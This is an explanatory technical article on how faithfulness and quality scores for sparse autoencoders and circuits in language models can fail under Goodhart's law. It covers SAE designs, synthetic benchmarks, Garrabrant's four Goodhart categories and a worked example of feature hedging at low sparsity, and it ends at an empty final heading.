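# Goodhart failure modes of sparse autoencoder and circuit faithfulness metrics

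## Sparse autoencoders, circuits and the scores used to judge them

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by the calculations inside it. Much of this research on language models uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuits. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites a model's internal state as a short list of active units, each of which ideally stands for something a person can name. A circuit is the part of a model that carries out a particular task. Researchers compare SAEs and circuits by numerical scores because they cannot directly observe whether an explanation matches what the model computes. These scores are subject to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimize for it, so a method can score better while its explanation stays the same or gets worse.

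### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passing each token through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model represents each token as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has an attention block that moves information between tokens and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to a running sum called the residual stream. The MLP's hidden units are called neurons.

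A feature is a property that the model itself represents, such as "this text is in French" or "the subject is plural". Most work on SAEs assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, an idea that *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) made standard. The activation vector h is then a weighted sum of directions,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where the number fᵢ gives the strength of feature i on this input and the vector wᵢ gives its direction.

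A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If a model represents more features than that, which is called superposition, some of their directions must overlap. A readout along one direction then also picks up part of its neighbors, which is called interference. Interference stays low as long as features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present on any one input. For example, suppose a one-dimensional space stores two features that are never negative as the difference f₁ − f₂. When only one feature is present, the sign of the stored number identifies it and the size gives its strength. Setting negative values to zero therefore recovers f₁, and negating the number first recovers f₂. This method fails only when both features are present, which almost never happens if they are sparse. A purely linear readout does much worse. *Feature Superposition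 in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that it leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

Superposition became the leading explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited this example in concluding that individual neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, and turned to units learned by a separate network. However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a model can keep all its feature directions perpendicular and still have polysemantic neurons if those directions do not line up with the neurons' axes.

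### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of x. In the basic version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it up to notation,

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

where E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z belongs to one latent. A row of E and an entry of c fix when the latent fires, and a column of D is the direction it writes into the reconstruction x̂. The dictionary of latents is usually much larger than the dimension of x. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4.

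Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimize

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, and the constant λ sets how heavily training penalizes it. Without a limit on activity, an SAE could copy its input through many meaningless latents. Researchers want to limit L0, the average number of latents that fire on one input, but a count does not change smoothly, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They penalize the sum of values instead, but this also shrinks the values of latents that should fire strongly. Most later designs replace this penalty or change which latents may fire.

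| SAE type | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Every latent above zero fires; the penalty λ keeps their number down |
| TopK | Only the k largest latents fire on each input, with no penalty |
| BatchTopK | The limit k holds on average over a batch, so some inputs use more latents than others |
| JumpReLU | A latent keeps its full value above a threshold and is zero below it |
| Matryoshka | Training asks nested subsets of the dictionary each to rebuild the input alone, which pushes general concepts into the smallest subset |
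| Matching Pursuit | Latents fire one after another, each fitted to what the previous ones left over |

With TopK, whether a latent fires depends on how strongly the others respond, whereas JumpReLU applies a threshold to each latent separately. For this reason, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports switching from TopK to JumpReLU after training, using a threshold that kept the average number of active latents at k.

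### Circuits and ablation

A model's computation forms a graph whose nodes are individual units, such as neurons or SAE latents, and whose edges are the influences of earlier units on later ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph that underlies the model's behavior on a specific task.

Verb agreement is a simple example. A competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". To do this, it must represent whether the subject is singular or plural and carry that information to the output. Suppose a researcher suspects that two hundred neurons do this. The researcher can test this by running the model on "The parents" while holding every other neuron at its average value over many sentences, so that those other neurons carry no information about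 this particular sentence. If the model still gives "are" the higher probability, the two hundred neurons are enough to produce the correct agreement under these conditions.

Replacing an activation in this way is called ablation. The replacement can be the average, zero or the value from a different input, and the choice affects the result. Ablation is a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes one thing inside the model and observes the effect on the output. This gives stronger evidence than a correlation between the neuron and the plural subject would.

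To turn the test into a number, Arora and colleagues measure how far the model's raw score for the right verb exceeds its score for the wrong one. Call this margin m. The faithfulness score is

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing))

where m(circuit) is the margin with everything outside the circuit ablated, and m(nothing) is the margin with every node ablated. If the full model has a margin of 5, the fully ablated model a margin of 1 and the circuit a margin of 4.6, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. They pair it with a second score, completeness, for which they ablate the circuit and leave everything else alone. A good circuit should then leave almost no margin, so completeness should be near 0. They choose the nodes on 300 pairs of sentences per task, ranking them by an estimate of each node's influence, and calculate both scores on 40 pairs held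 back for the purpose.

### What the scores stand in for

An SAE's latents are meant to match features the model uses, and a circuit is meant to be the mechanism by which the model does the task. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can show that the information "plural subject" is present in the activations, but to show that the model relies on it, someone has to change that information and see the behavior change. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, from the presence of a property in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation.

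Researchers cannot check either goal against known correct answers in a real language model. Training produces weights but no list of features, so researchers train SAEs on substitutes such as sparsity and reconstruction, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) observe in *SAEBench*. Many different dictionaries can add up to the same activation vector, so a small reconstruction error does not show which of them, if any, contains the model's own features. Circuits are hard to check for a related reason. Ablation shows what a model does while most of it is set to artificial values, and researchers have to infer from this what the intact model does. Two different subgraphs may also pass the same test.

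So the field relies on many proxies. SAEBench contains eight, which Karvonen and colleagues sort by purpose: reconstructing the model's behavior, detecting known concepts, providing descriptions that a language model can use to predict when a latent fires, and separating concepts that ought to be independent. Some are close to a practical use, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model, but none compares latents with the model's true features. Gao and colleagues had already stated that their ultimate goal was to find features useful for applications, not to improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Scores on these proxies can be only loosely connected to that goal. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting point score close to fully trained SAEs on several of these evaluations.

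Researchers often want a latent to be monosemantic, or to have a single meaning. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria in current use. A latent may count as monosemantic if it fires on a coherent set of inputs, detects one concept reliably, has a short description, plays one causal role, or is hard to split into smaller parts. The same latent can meet one criterion and fail another. The causal criterion is closest to the goal of matching a feature the model uses, but most automated scores test one of the other four.

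### A test bed with known answers

The true features of a real language model are unknown, but SAEs can be tested on synthetic data whose features are known. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from a chosen set of features, trains SAEs on the activations alone, and then compares the SAEs' latents with those features. The standard version, SynthSAEBench-16k, has 16,384 features in a space of 768 dimensions, the same width as the small language model Pythia-160M.

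Each feature is a random vector of length one, adjusted slightly to reduce accidental overlap with the others. Some overlap remains because there are more than twenty features per dimension. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbor averages about 0.15, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. Each activation vector is generated as follows.

1. They draw one random number per feature from a correlated normal distribution, and a feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold. The thresholds produce Zipfian firing rates, under which a few features are common and most are rare. The rates run from 40% of samples for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.
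2. Each firing feature receives a random strength, on average 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest.
3. A hierarchy removes some of the firings. About two thirds of the features sit in 128 trees, like "poodle" under "dog" under "animal". A child can fire only when its parent fires, and only one child of the same parent can fire at a time.
4. The activation is the sum of the surviving features' directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant offset.

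About 34 features are active in an average sample. The test includes correlation and hierarchy because both cause trouble for SAEs on real models. Earlier artificial tests typically used fewer than ten independently firing features, and they left out correlation and hierarchy or studied them one at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. They expect SAEs on real models to always be too small as well, and nobody knows how many features a real model has.

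Knowing the features permits two scores that no real language model allows. The F1 score concerns firing. For each latent, take the feature whose direction is most similar to the latent's decoder direction, and treat the latent as a detector for that feature. Precision P is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was really active. Recall R is the share of the feature's appearances that the latent caught. Then

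F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and the SAE's score is the mean over its latents. A "dog" latent that fires 100 times, 90 of them correctly, and misses 90 other dogs has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.64.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the directions of an SAE's latents match those of the features. An algorithm pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total absolute cosine similarity is as large as possible, and MCC is the average similarity of the pairs. Because each feature can be paired only once, twenty latents that all point at "dog" lower an SAE's MCC, even though all twenty could do well on F1. Random latents would also score above zero. With so many features in 768 dimensions, the similarity between a random direction and its nearest feature is probably not far from the 0.15 between neighboring features.

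In the first results, no SAE solved the benchmark. The best type, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while ordinary classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not fully extract. Nonlinear features can't explain the shortfall, since the benchmark's features are linear directions by construction. The conference version of *SynthSAEBench* describes the benchmark as a "controlled lower-bound test", meaning that an SAE design that fails under these favorable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. Success would be weaker evidence, because real features may not all be linear, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to guess how many features to include and how strongly to correlate them. For circuits, they mention InterpBench, a set of partly synthetic transformers built for testing methods that search for circuits.

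### Sparse autoencoders and neurons in late 2026

SAEs remain in use, though they no longer dominate the field's plans. Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new variant that works on averages over a whole turn of conversation. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could attack directly. A year later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, away from a complete decomposition of models and towards safety work with near-term results. Newer ways to read activations include the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which trains one language model to describe an activation in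 words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. As with SAEs, the training target is reconstruction, which does not directly reward a faithful description.

A more basic challenge is whether SAEs are needed at all. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the field had misread its classic examples of superposition and that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable as they stand. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original car example. Based on preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, the essay estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata concedes that the estimate depends on where one draws the line between one job and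 two.

Other work supports the same conclusion. On verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness with about 200 MLP neurons, and circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector, which have no special status. Using the neurons themselves made circuits about a hundred times smaller, which accounts for part of the change. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They still found some neurons that are truly polysemantic.

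In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's. One of their neurons adds the name "John" both where it refers to John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and where it refers to the Gospel writer, so its output is consistent even though its inputs look unrelated. In their practical tests, reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

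*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the sparsity result by applying the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. On each token, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the count rose with model size from about 14,000 to about 286,000, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. Including a block that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched raises the share of active neurons kept in the model they tested from 7.8% to about 18%. These results are compatible with single neurons having clear jobs, but an explanation that needs hundreds of thousands of neurons for one token is hard to read.

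If Cammarata is right, researchers who train an SAE on an MLP are searching for hidden units where the model already has usable ones, and they should be somewhat suspicious of a latent that matches no neuron. The argument applies less to the residual stream, where the SAEs in SAEBench were trained, because it has no neurons to use instead. Researchers would also still need proxies, because the case for neurons is based on ablation losses, faithfulness scores and machine-written descriptions, much the same kinds of evidence they have used for SAEs.

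## The four Goodhart effects and how to tell them apart

The economist Charles Goodhart formulated Goodhart's law in 1975 in work on British monetary policy. The law does not explain why a measure stops working, and for interpretability the reason matters. Running a benchmark again will reveal that a new SAE came first by luck, but it will not reveal that an SAE exploits a flaw in the benchmark, because that SAE will come first every time.

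Scott Garrabrant proposed four Goodhart mechanisms in 2017, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave each a simple model. In these models, a regulator wants a high value of a goal G but sees only a metric M, and accepts every case in which M exceeds a cutoff. In interpretability, the regulator is a researcher and each case is a trained SAE or a candidate circuit. G is how closely the case matches what the network computes, and M is its score.

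### The four effects

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise. In the model

M = G + noise

a case can reach a high score through real quality, through luck or through some of both. Picking the highest scores therefore also picks the luckiest cases, and the goal turns out lower than the score suggests. If both parts follow normal distributions, the expected goal is

E[G | M = m] = mean(G) + (m − mean(M)) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

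as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show. Suppose real differences between SAEs account for three quarters of the variance in their scores. An SAE that scores 8 points above average is then, on average, only 6 points better. It is still the best choice on the evidence available.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the score is related to the goal over the ordinary range and the relation breaks further out. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In a change of regime, the relation itself is different beyond a threshold a:

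G = M + x where M ≤ a

G = M + y where M > a

One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. In the other version, model insufficiency, a single relation holds over the whole range, but people have adopted too simple a form of it because they saw only part of that range. If the goal G and the score M are related by G = M − M²/20, they differ by only 0.2 when M is 2. But G peaks at 5, when M is 10, and is back at zero when M reaches 20.

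A score that leaves out something valuable can produce the same rise and fall. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* considers a world whose value is x + y, where only x is measurable and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Starting from x = y = 3, with a value of 6, an optimizer can raise x to about 3.6 without lowering y, which raises the value to about 6.6. Any further increase in x forces y down, and at the highest possible x the value is only about 4.25. If the optimizer instead starts from x = y = 2, with a value of 4, the same end point is a slight improvement, so optimizing an incomplete score does not always leave things worse than before.

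Causal Goodhart comes from acting on the system instead of choosing among cases. The score and the goal are correlated, but the action that raises the score does not do so by advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three variants, which differ in where the regulator intervenes.

- Shared cause: a third factor drives both the score and the goal. If a researcher pushes this factor to its maximum, both may improve, but the remaining differences in score are then noise and no longer help anyone choose.
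- Intermediary: the goal affects some middle variable, which affects the score. For example, a latent that matches a real feature may fire on similar texts, which are easy to describe. A method that makes latents fire on similar texts for some other reason gets the same good descriptions without the match.
- Metric manipulation: the regulator changes the score directly, like a teacher who alters grades. A researcher who reports whichever type of ablation gives a circuit the higher faithfulness score is doing this, because the circuit stays the same.

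Causal Goodhart effects can occur without any misunderstanding. Building many windmills in one place can reduce the wind there, even if the builders measured it perfectly beforehand.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's best-known case is the cobra effect, named after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them. An agent can also benefit without a bounty if it knows which irrelevant factor raises the score the regulator uses. It can tie its goal to that factor, so that the regulator advances the agent's goal by selecting for high scores. In each case the agent works through noise, extreme values or interventions, so the label "adversarial" specifies who causes a failure but not how it happens.

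### When noise alone does harm

In the example above, the highest score is still the best bet, so regressional Goodhart looks harmless there. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this depends on how common very large errors are. Extreme values are vanishingly rare in a normal distribution, which has light tails, but in a heavy-tailed power-law distribution an error ten times as large is rarer only by some fixed factor. The paper assumes that the error is independent of the goal, keeps only the top fraction of cases by score, and calculates what happens as that fraction shrinks.

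| Goal | Error | Result of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The goal keeps rising, while its correlation with the score fades very slowly |
| Bounded | Exponential | The goal rises and then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | The goal rises and then falls back to the average of unselected cases |
| Power law | Power law, thinner tail than the goal | The correlation among the top cases approaches 1 |
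| Power law | Power law, much thicker tail than the goal | The correlation among the top cases turns negative |

Suppose the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 across all cases. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formula, if the errors are normal, the score stays useful even when selecting only about the best one in 50 billion. With power-law errors, selecting fewer than the top 14% may already be counterproductive, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

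*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) explains why. A very high score requires an unusual combination of quality and error. If errors have light tails, a moderately large amount of each is more likely than one huge error, so high-scoring cases tend to have some quality too. If errors have heavy tails, a very high score most likely comes from a single huge error, and a case's quality hardly affects its chance of scoring that high. As long as the errors are independent of the goal, selection still cannot do worse on average than picking at random, so the harm is limited to losing the gains from milder selection.

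*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption, which is a strong one, and classifies outcomes mainly by where the goal ends up. In the benign case, the correlation between score and goal fades but the goal still reaches its maximum. In the weak case, the goal stays below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. A fall back to the average therefore counts as weak, although El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called it strong.

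If the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more, the effect remains benign even when the two are correlated. But Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong case, in which the largest errors tend to fall on the worst cases. Selecting for a high score then drives the goal to zero, and does so faster when the errors have lighter tails, the opposite of what happens with independent errors. For an interpretability benchmark, the effect therefore depends on both how large the errors can get and which SAEs or circuits they fall on. Neither can be learned from the theorems, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

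### Questions to ask of an interpretability score

Garrabrant's test for a causal failure is to select cases that happen to have a high score instead of intervening to raise the score. If the failure disappears, it was causal. The usual example is basketball, where choosing tall people improves a team but putting short players in high heels does not. A researcher could apply the test by training several hundred SAEs with ordinary settings, picking the highest scorers, and comparing them with SAEs tuned to reach the same score. If the tuned SAEs match the model's features less well, the tuning raised the score in a way that bypassed the goal. The test is limited in practice because ordinary training may never produce a score as high as tuning does.

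Noise is easier to detect. The researcher can retrain the winning SAE from another random seed and evaluate it on fresh text, which resamples the noise. In the earlier example, the lead should shrink from 8 points to about 6. Any remaining lead may still not mean the SAE is better, because reseeding doesn't remove systematic error.

Detecting extremal Goodhart requires a curve of the goal against the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such a curve for reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. They let one large reward model stand in for people's true preferences, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and used the smaller ones as proxies. In one version of the experiment, a language model wrote n answers and the proxy picked its favorite. As n grew, the true score followed

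R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants and d measures how far the selected answers had moved from the language model's usual ones. The true score therefore peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that noise cannot cause this fall if it is normal or stays within narrow bounds, and they attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart.

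Heavy-tailed noise could produce the same curve, but reseeding can tell the two apart. A score raised by a rare, large error will drop when the error is drawn again, whereas a score reached by an extreme method will stay high. A curve without a rise and fall does not show that the score is reliable. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that an imperfect proxy can also lead to steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery.

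The test for causal Goodhart is whether someone can raise the score at any level while the goal stays fixed. Wahi gives an example from a production system in which a language model judged the reasoning behind defect reports. A prompt change that imitated the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Answering the last two questions requires a way to measure the goal. SynthSAEBench provides one for SAEs because its features are known. On a real language model, researchers have to use a second score instead, which helps only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first.

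In a fifth kind of failure, the score never tracked the goal, even before anyone optimized it. Wahi separates this from failures caused by optimization by comparing the gap between proxy and goal before and after optimization. If a score overrates ordinary SAEs by 3 points and optimized ones by 5, optimization accounts for only 2 points. The gap alone does not prove that anything is wrong, because a score that overrates every SAE by the same amount still ranks them correctly. A more direct check is whether the score separates good cases from bad ones before anyone has tuned for it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which SAEs with nearly random directions scored close to fully trained ones. This suggests that some SAE scores may fail the check, in which case optimizing them less would not help.

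### Gradient descent as the hard case

Garrabrant's test relies on a distinction between selecting and intervening, but gradient descent, the standard way to train an SAE, does some of both. It searches possible SAEs for one with a low loss, and it also changes every weight of a particular SAE in the direction that lowers that loss.

Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection, which can try many options and keep the best, from control, which gets only one attempt, as with a guided missile. Demski counts gradient descent as selection, but adds that a search limited to small changes to its current option resembles a controller working inside a selection process. On this view, the final SAE is a selected option, and the training steps that produced it are a series of interventions.

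The way an optimizer reaches a given proxy value can affect the true value it gets. Garrabrant's *How does Gradient Descent Interact with Goodhart?* proposed an experiment to measure this effect. The experimenter takes a true function and an imperfect proxy for it, draws random points, and moves a copy of those points uphill on the proxy by gradient steps. The experimenter then compares original and moved points that have the same proxy value, so any difference in true value comes from how the points reached it.

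Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a colleague ran the experiment with small neural networks, using a million random points and a proxy fitted to 50 values of the true function. Points moved by gradient steps were fairly consistently worse on the true function than random points with the same proxy value. When they fitted the proxy to the true function's slopes instead of its values, the moved points were better. Gradient steps follow the proxy's slopes, so they seem to do harm mainly when those slopes are wrong. These were toy functions, and the experiment does not show which result is typical of SAE training.

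Errors in a proxy can also stall gradient descent before it reaches a good solution, even when the proxy's maximum is in the right place. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) considers a language model trained by policy gradient, a method that makes outputs with high rewards more likely. If a bad output's proxy reward is above the current average but below that of the best output, training can stall near the bad output.

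One failure can therefore carry two labels. Suppose an SAE under a strong sparsity penalty merges two correlated features into one latent. The merger lowers the loss without improving the match to the model, so it is causal. If it happens only when the penalty exceeds a certain strength, it is also extremal. The following rule assigns one label by checking four conditions in order:

1. If the score does not track the goal among ordinary, untuned cases, it is an invalid score and no Goodhart effect is involved.
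2. If the gain disappears on reseeding, the failure is regressional.
3. If someone can raise the score at ordinary levels without improving the goal, the failure is causal.
4. If the score tracks the goal at ordinary levels and stops doing so only beyond some point, the failure is extremal.

The merged latent is extremal by this rule. If an agent with a different goal caused the failure, the failure also gets a second label, "adversarial".

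The rule has drawbacks. It classifies failures by when they begin, so the label "extremal" can hide a bypass that a researcher would want to know about. When only part of a gain disappears on reseeding, the rest needs a separate label. The rule also depends on what counts as an ordinary level, which changes as methods improve. If *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) is right that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, researchers can apply the last condition only in hindsight.

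Maier and colleagues also discuss systems that change the thing they are measured on, such as a recommendation system that alters its users' tastes. SAE training usually avoids this problem because the language model stays frozen, so the features the SAE is meant to find do not change. Training the language model itself to score well on interpretability would remove this protection.

### Objections to the taxonomy

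The categories arguably overlap. Gao, Schulman and Hilton illustrate both extremal and causal Goodhart with a reward model that favors long answers. The failure is extremal if longer answers are better up to a point, and causal if length only correlates with another quality, such as being informative. You can't tell which it is from the long answers alone. They also treat regressional Goodhart as the special case of causal Goodhart that involves noise, and expect the two to look alike in their data.

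Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the effects often occur together. They add that the same mistake about causes can lead to a regressional or extremal failure when people select cases, and to a causal failure when they intervene. A label therefore applies to a particular use of a score, and the same score can fail in different ways when it is used differently.

Critics have also argued that regressional Goodhart stretches the definition of Goodhart's law. If taller people are better basketball players on average, choosing by height gives a worse team than choosing by skill, but height remains as good a guide among the very tall as among everyone else. The team is worse because height was an imperfect measure from the start. Manheim replied by citing his paper with Garrabrant, which links the regressional effect to the fact that when two quantities are correlated, the cases that score highest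 on one are rarely the very best on the other. This makes the effect less trivial but does not show that the measure gets worse. The category is still useful for interpretability because it separates leads that come from a lucky seed, which call for more runs, from leads that come from a flaw in the score, which call for a different score.

The adversarial category is the least settled. It is defined in terms of agents, while the regressional and extremal categories are defined in terms of statistics, so it is hard to show that the list is complete or free of overlap. Manheim agreed that the adversarial category was less clear than the others and needed more work. He later concluded that failures in systems with several agents are the same kinds that occur with a single agent, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

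## The sparsity–reconstruction frontier

Researchers have long judged SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues observe that most work before their benchmark measured progress by such proxies, whose practical relevance was unclear. Training directly optimizes these two quantities, so Goodhart effects are likely to appear in them first.

### How a frontier plot ranks SAEs

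L0, the average number of latents that fire on one input, measures sparsity. Reconstruction has several measures. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many activations. Its size depends on how large the activations are, so researchers often convert it into variance explained,

variance explained = 1 − mean‖x − x̂‖² / mean‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average activation. An SAE that always outputs x̄ scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1.

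Loss recovered tests the reconstruction inside the language model. Researchers replace the real activation with x̂, let the model finish its prediction, and measure its loss, which is the penalty for giving the correct next token a low probability. Then

loss recovered = (L(ablated) − L(SAE)) / (L(ablated) − L(model))

where L(model) is the intact model's loss and L(ablated) is its loss with the activation set to zero. If these are 3 and 12, and the loss with the SAE is 3.5, loss recovered is 8.5/9, or 94%. Zeroing a whole activation does so much damage that even a mediocre reconstruction can score above 90%. The score can also miss a changed prediction. If the SAE preserves the probability of the correct token but reshuffles all the others, loss recovered is a perfect 1. Some researchers therefore use the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole predicted distribution has moved.

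A frontier plot has L0 on one axis and a reconstruction score on the other. Researchers train SAEs of each type at several values of L0 and join the points into a curve. The type with the better reconstruction at a given L0 ranks higher. This ranking assumes that, at equal L0, the SAE with the lower error has the better dictionary. It also assumes that any reasonably low L0 is as valid as any other, so that choosing between 30 and 100 only trades a shorter explanation against a more accurate reconstruction. Both assumptions fail in an example small enough to work out by hand.

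### A wrong dictionary with a lower error

Suppose a model has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with strength 1 when present. Of all inputs, 4% carry feature 1 alone, 4% carry feature 2 alone, 2% carry both and 90% carry neither. The features are positively correlated, because each appears on 6% of inputs and independent features would occur together on only 0.36%. An SAE has two latents, but only one may fire on each input.

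The correct dictionary has one latent for each feature. It reconstructs every input perfectly except those with both features, where it must leave one out. These inputs make up 2% of the data and each has a squared error of 1, so the mean squared error is 0.020.

Now tilt each latent by an angle θ towards the other feature, giving the directions (cos θ, sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ). Each latent's value is the projection of the input onto its direction, which is the best value it can take. For the input (1, 0), the first latent fires with value cos θ and misses a part with squared length 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ. For the input (1, 1), whose squared length is 2, either latent fires with value cos θ + sin θ, and the squared error is 2 − (cos θ + sin θ)² = 1 − sin 2θ. Weighting these errors by how often they occur gives

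error = 0.08 sin²θ + 0.02(1 − sin 2θ)

The slope of this expression is zero when 0.08 sin 2θ = 0.04 cos 2θ, so tan 2θ = 1/2 and θ is about 13.3 degrees.

| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error, correct dictionary | Squared error, tilted by 13.3° |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 8% | 0 | 0.053 |
| Both features | 2% | 1 | 0.553 |
| Neither | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | | 0.020 | 0.0153 |

The tilted dictionary adds a small error on common inputs but greatly reduces the error on inputs with both features, which raises variance explained from 82.3% to 86.5%. Researchers call this mixing of features "hedging". The latents in both dictionaries fire on the same inputs, so a score that checks only when latents fire, such as F1, would not change. But each latent's direction now contains 0.23 of the wrong feature for every 0.97 of the right one, so a researcher who switches off latent 1 to remove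 feature 1 also removes some of feature 2.

If both latents may fire, the correct dictionary again has the lower error. Its error is zero, while the tilted dictionary still has an error of 0.08 sin²θ, or about 0.004, on inputs with one feature. The second latent cannot remove this error because its activation would have to be negative.

### Low L0 in toy models

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports the same effect in trained SAEs. Its smaller experiment used five perpendicular features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 (the average number of features present per input) was 2. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE trained with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly.

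Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE at the correct solution but limited its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the four other features each picked up a component of the shared feature, but not of one another's features. When the researchers made the correlations negative, the latents picked up a negative component of the shared feature instead. They expect negative mixing to be common in language, where most topics rarely occur together. For example, a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of a "Harry Potter" feature.

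A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 11 again learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE mixed features in every latent, yet its MSE was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features and held to the same L0. At an L0 of 1 or 2, trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct SAE, although their latents barely resembled the features. A researcher comparing SAEs on a frontier plot in this range would therefore reject a perfect dictionary.

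Too high an L0 also causes mixing, but it does less harm, and many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 during training ended with the correct features, while SAEs that started at 2 and rose to the same L0 kept many wrong ones. The mixed solution seems to be a local minimum that is hard for gradient descent to leave.

Correlation has a weaker effect in SynthSAEBench-16k, which is more realistic. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between its features while keeping L0 at 25, variance explained rose for every type of SAE except Matryoshka, and F1 fell slightly. MCC showed no clear trend, probably because superposition and hierarchy have larger effects there.

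### Estimating the right L0 for a language model

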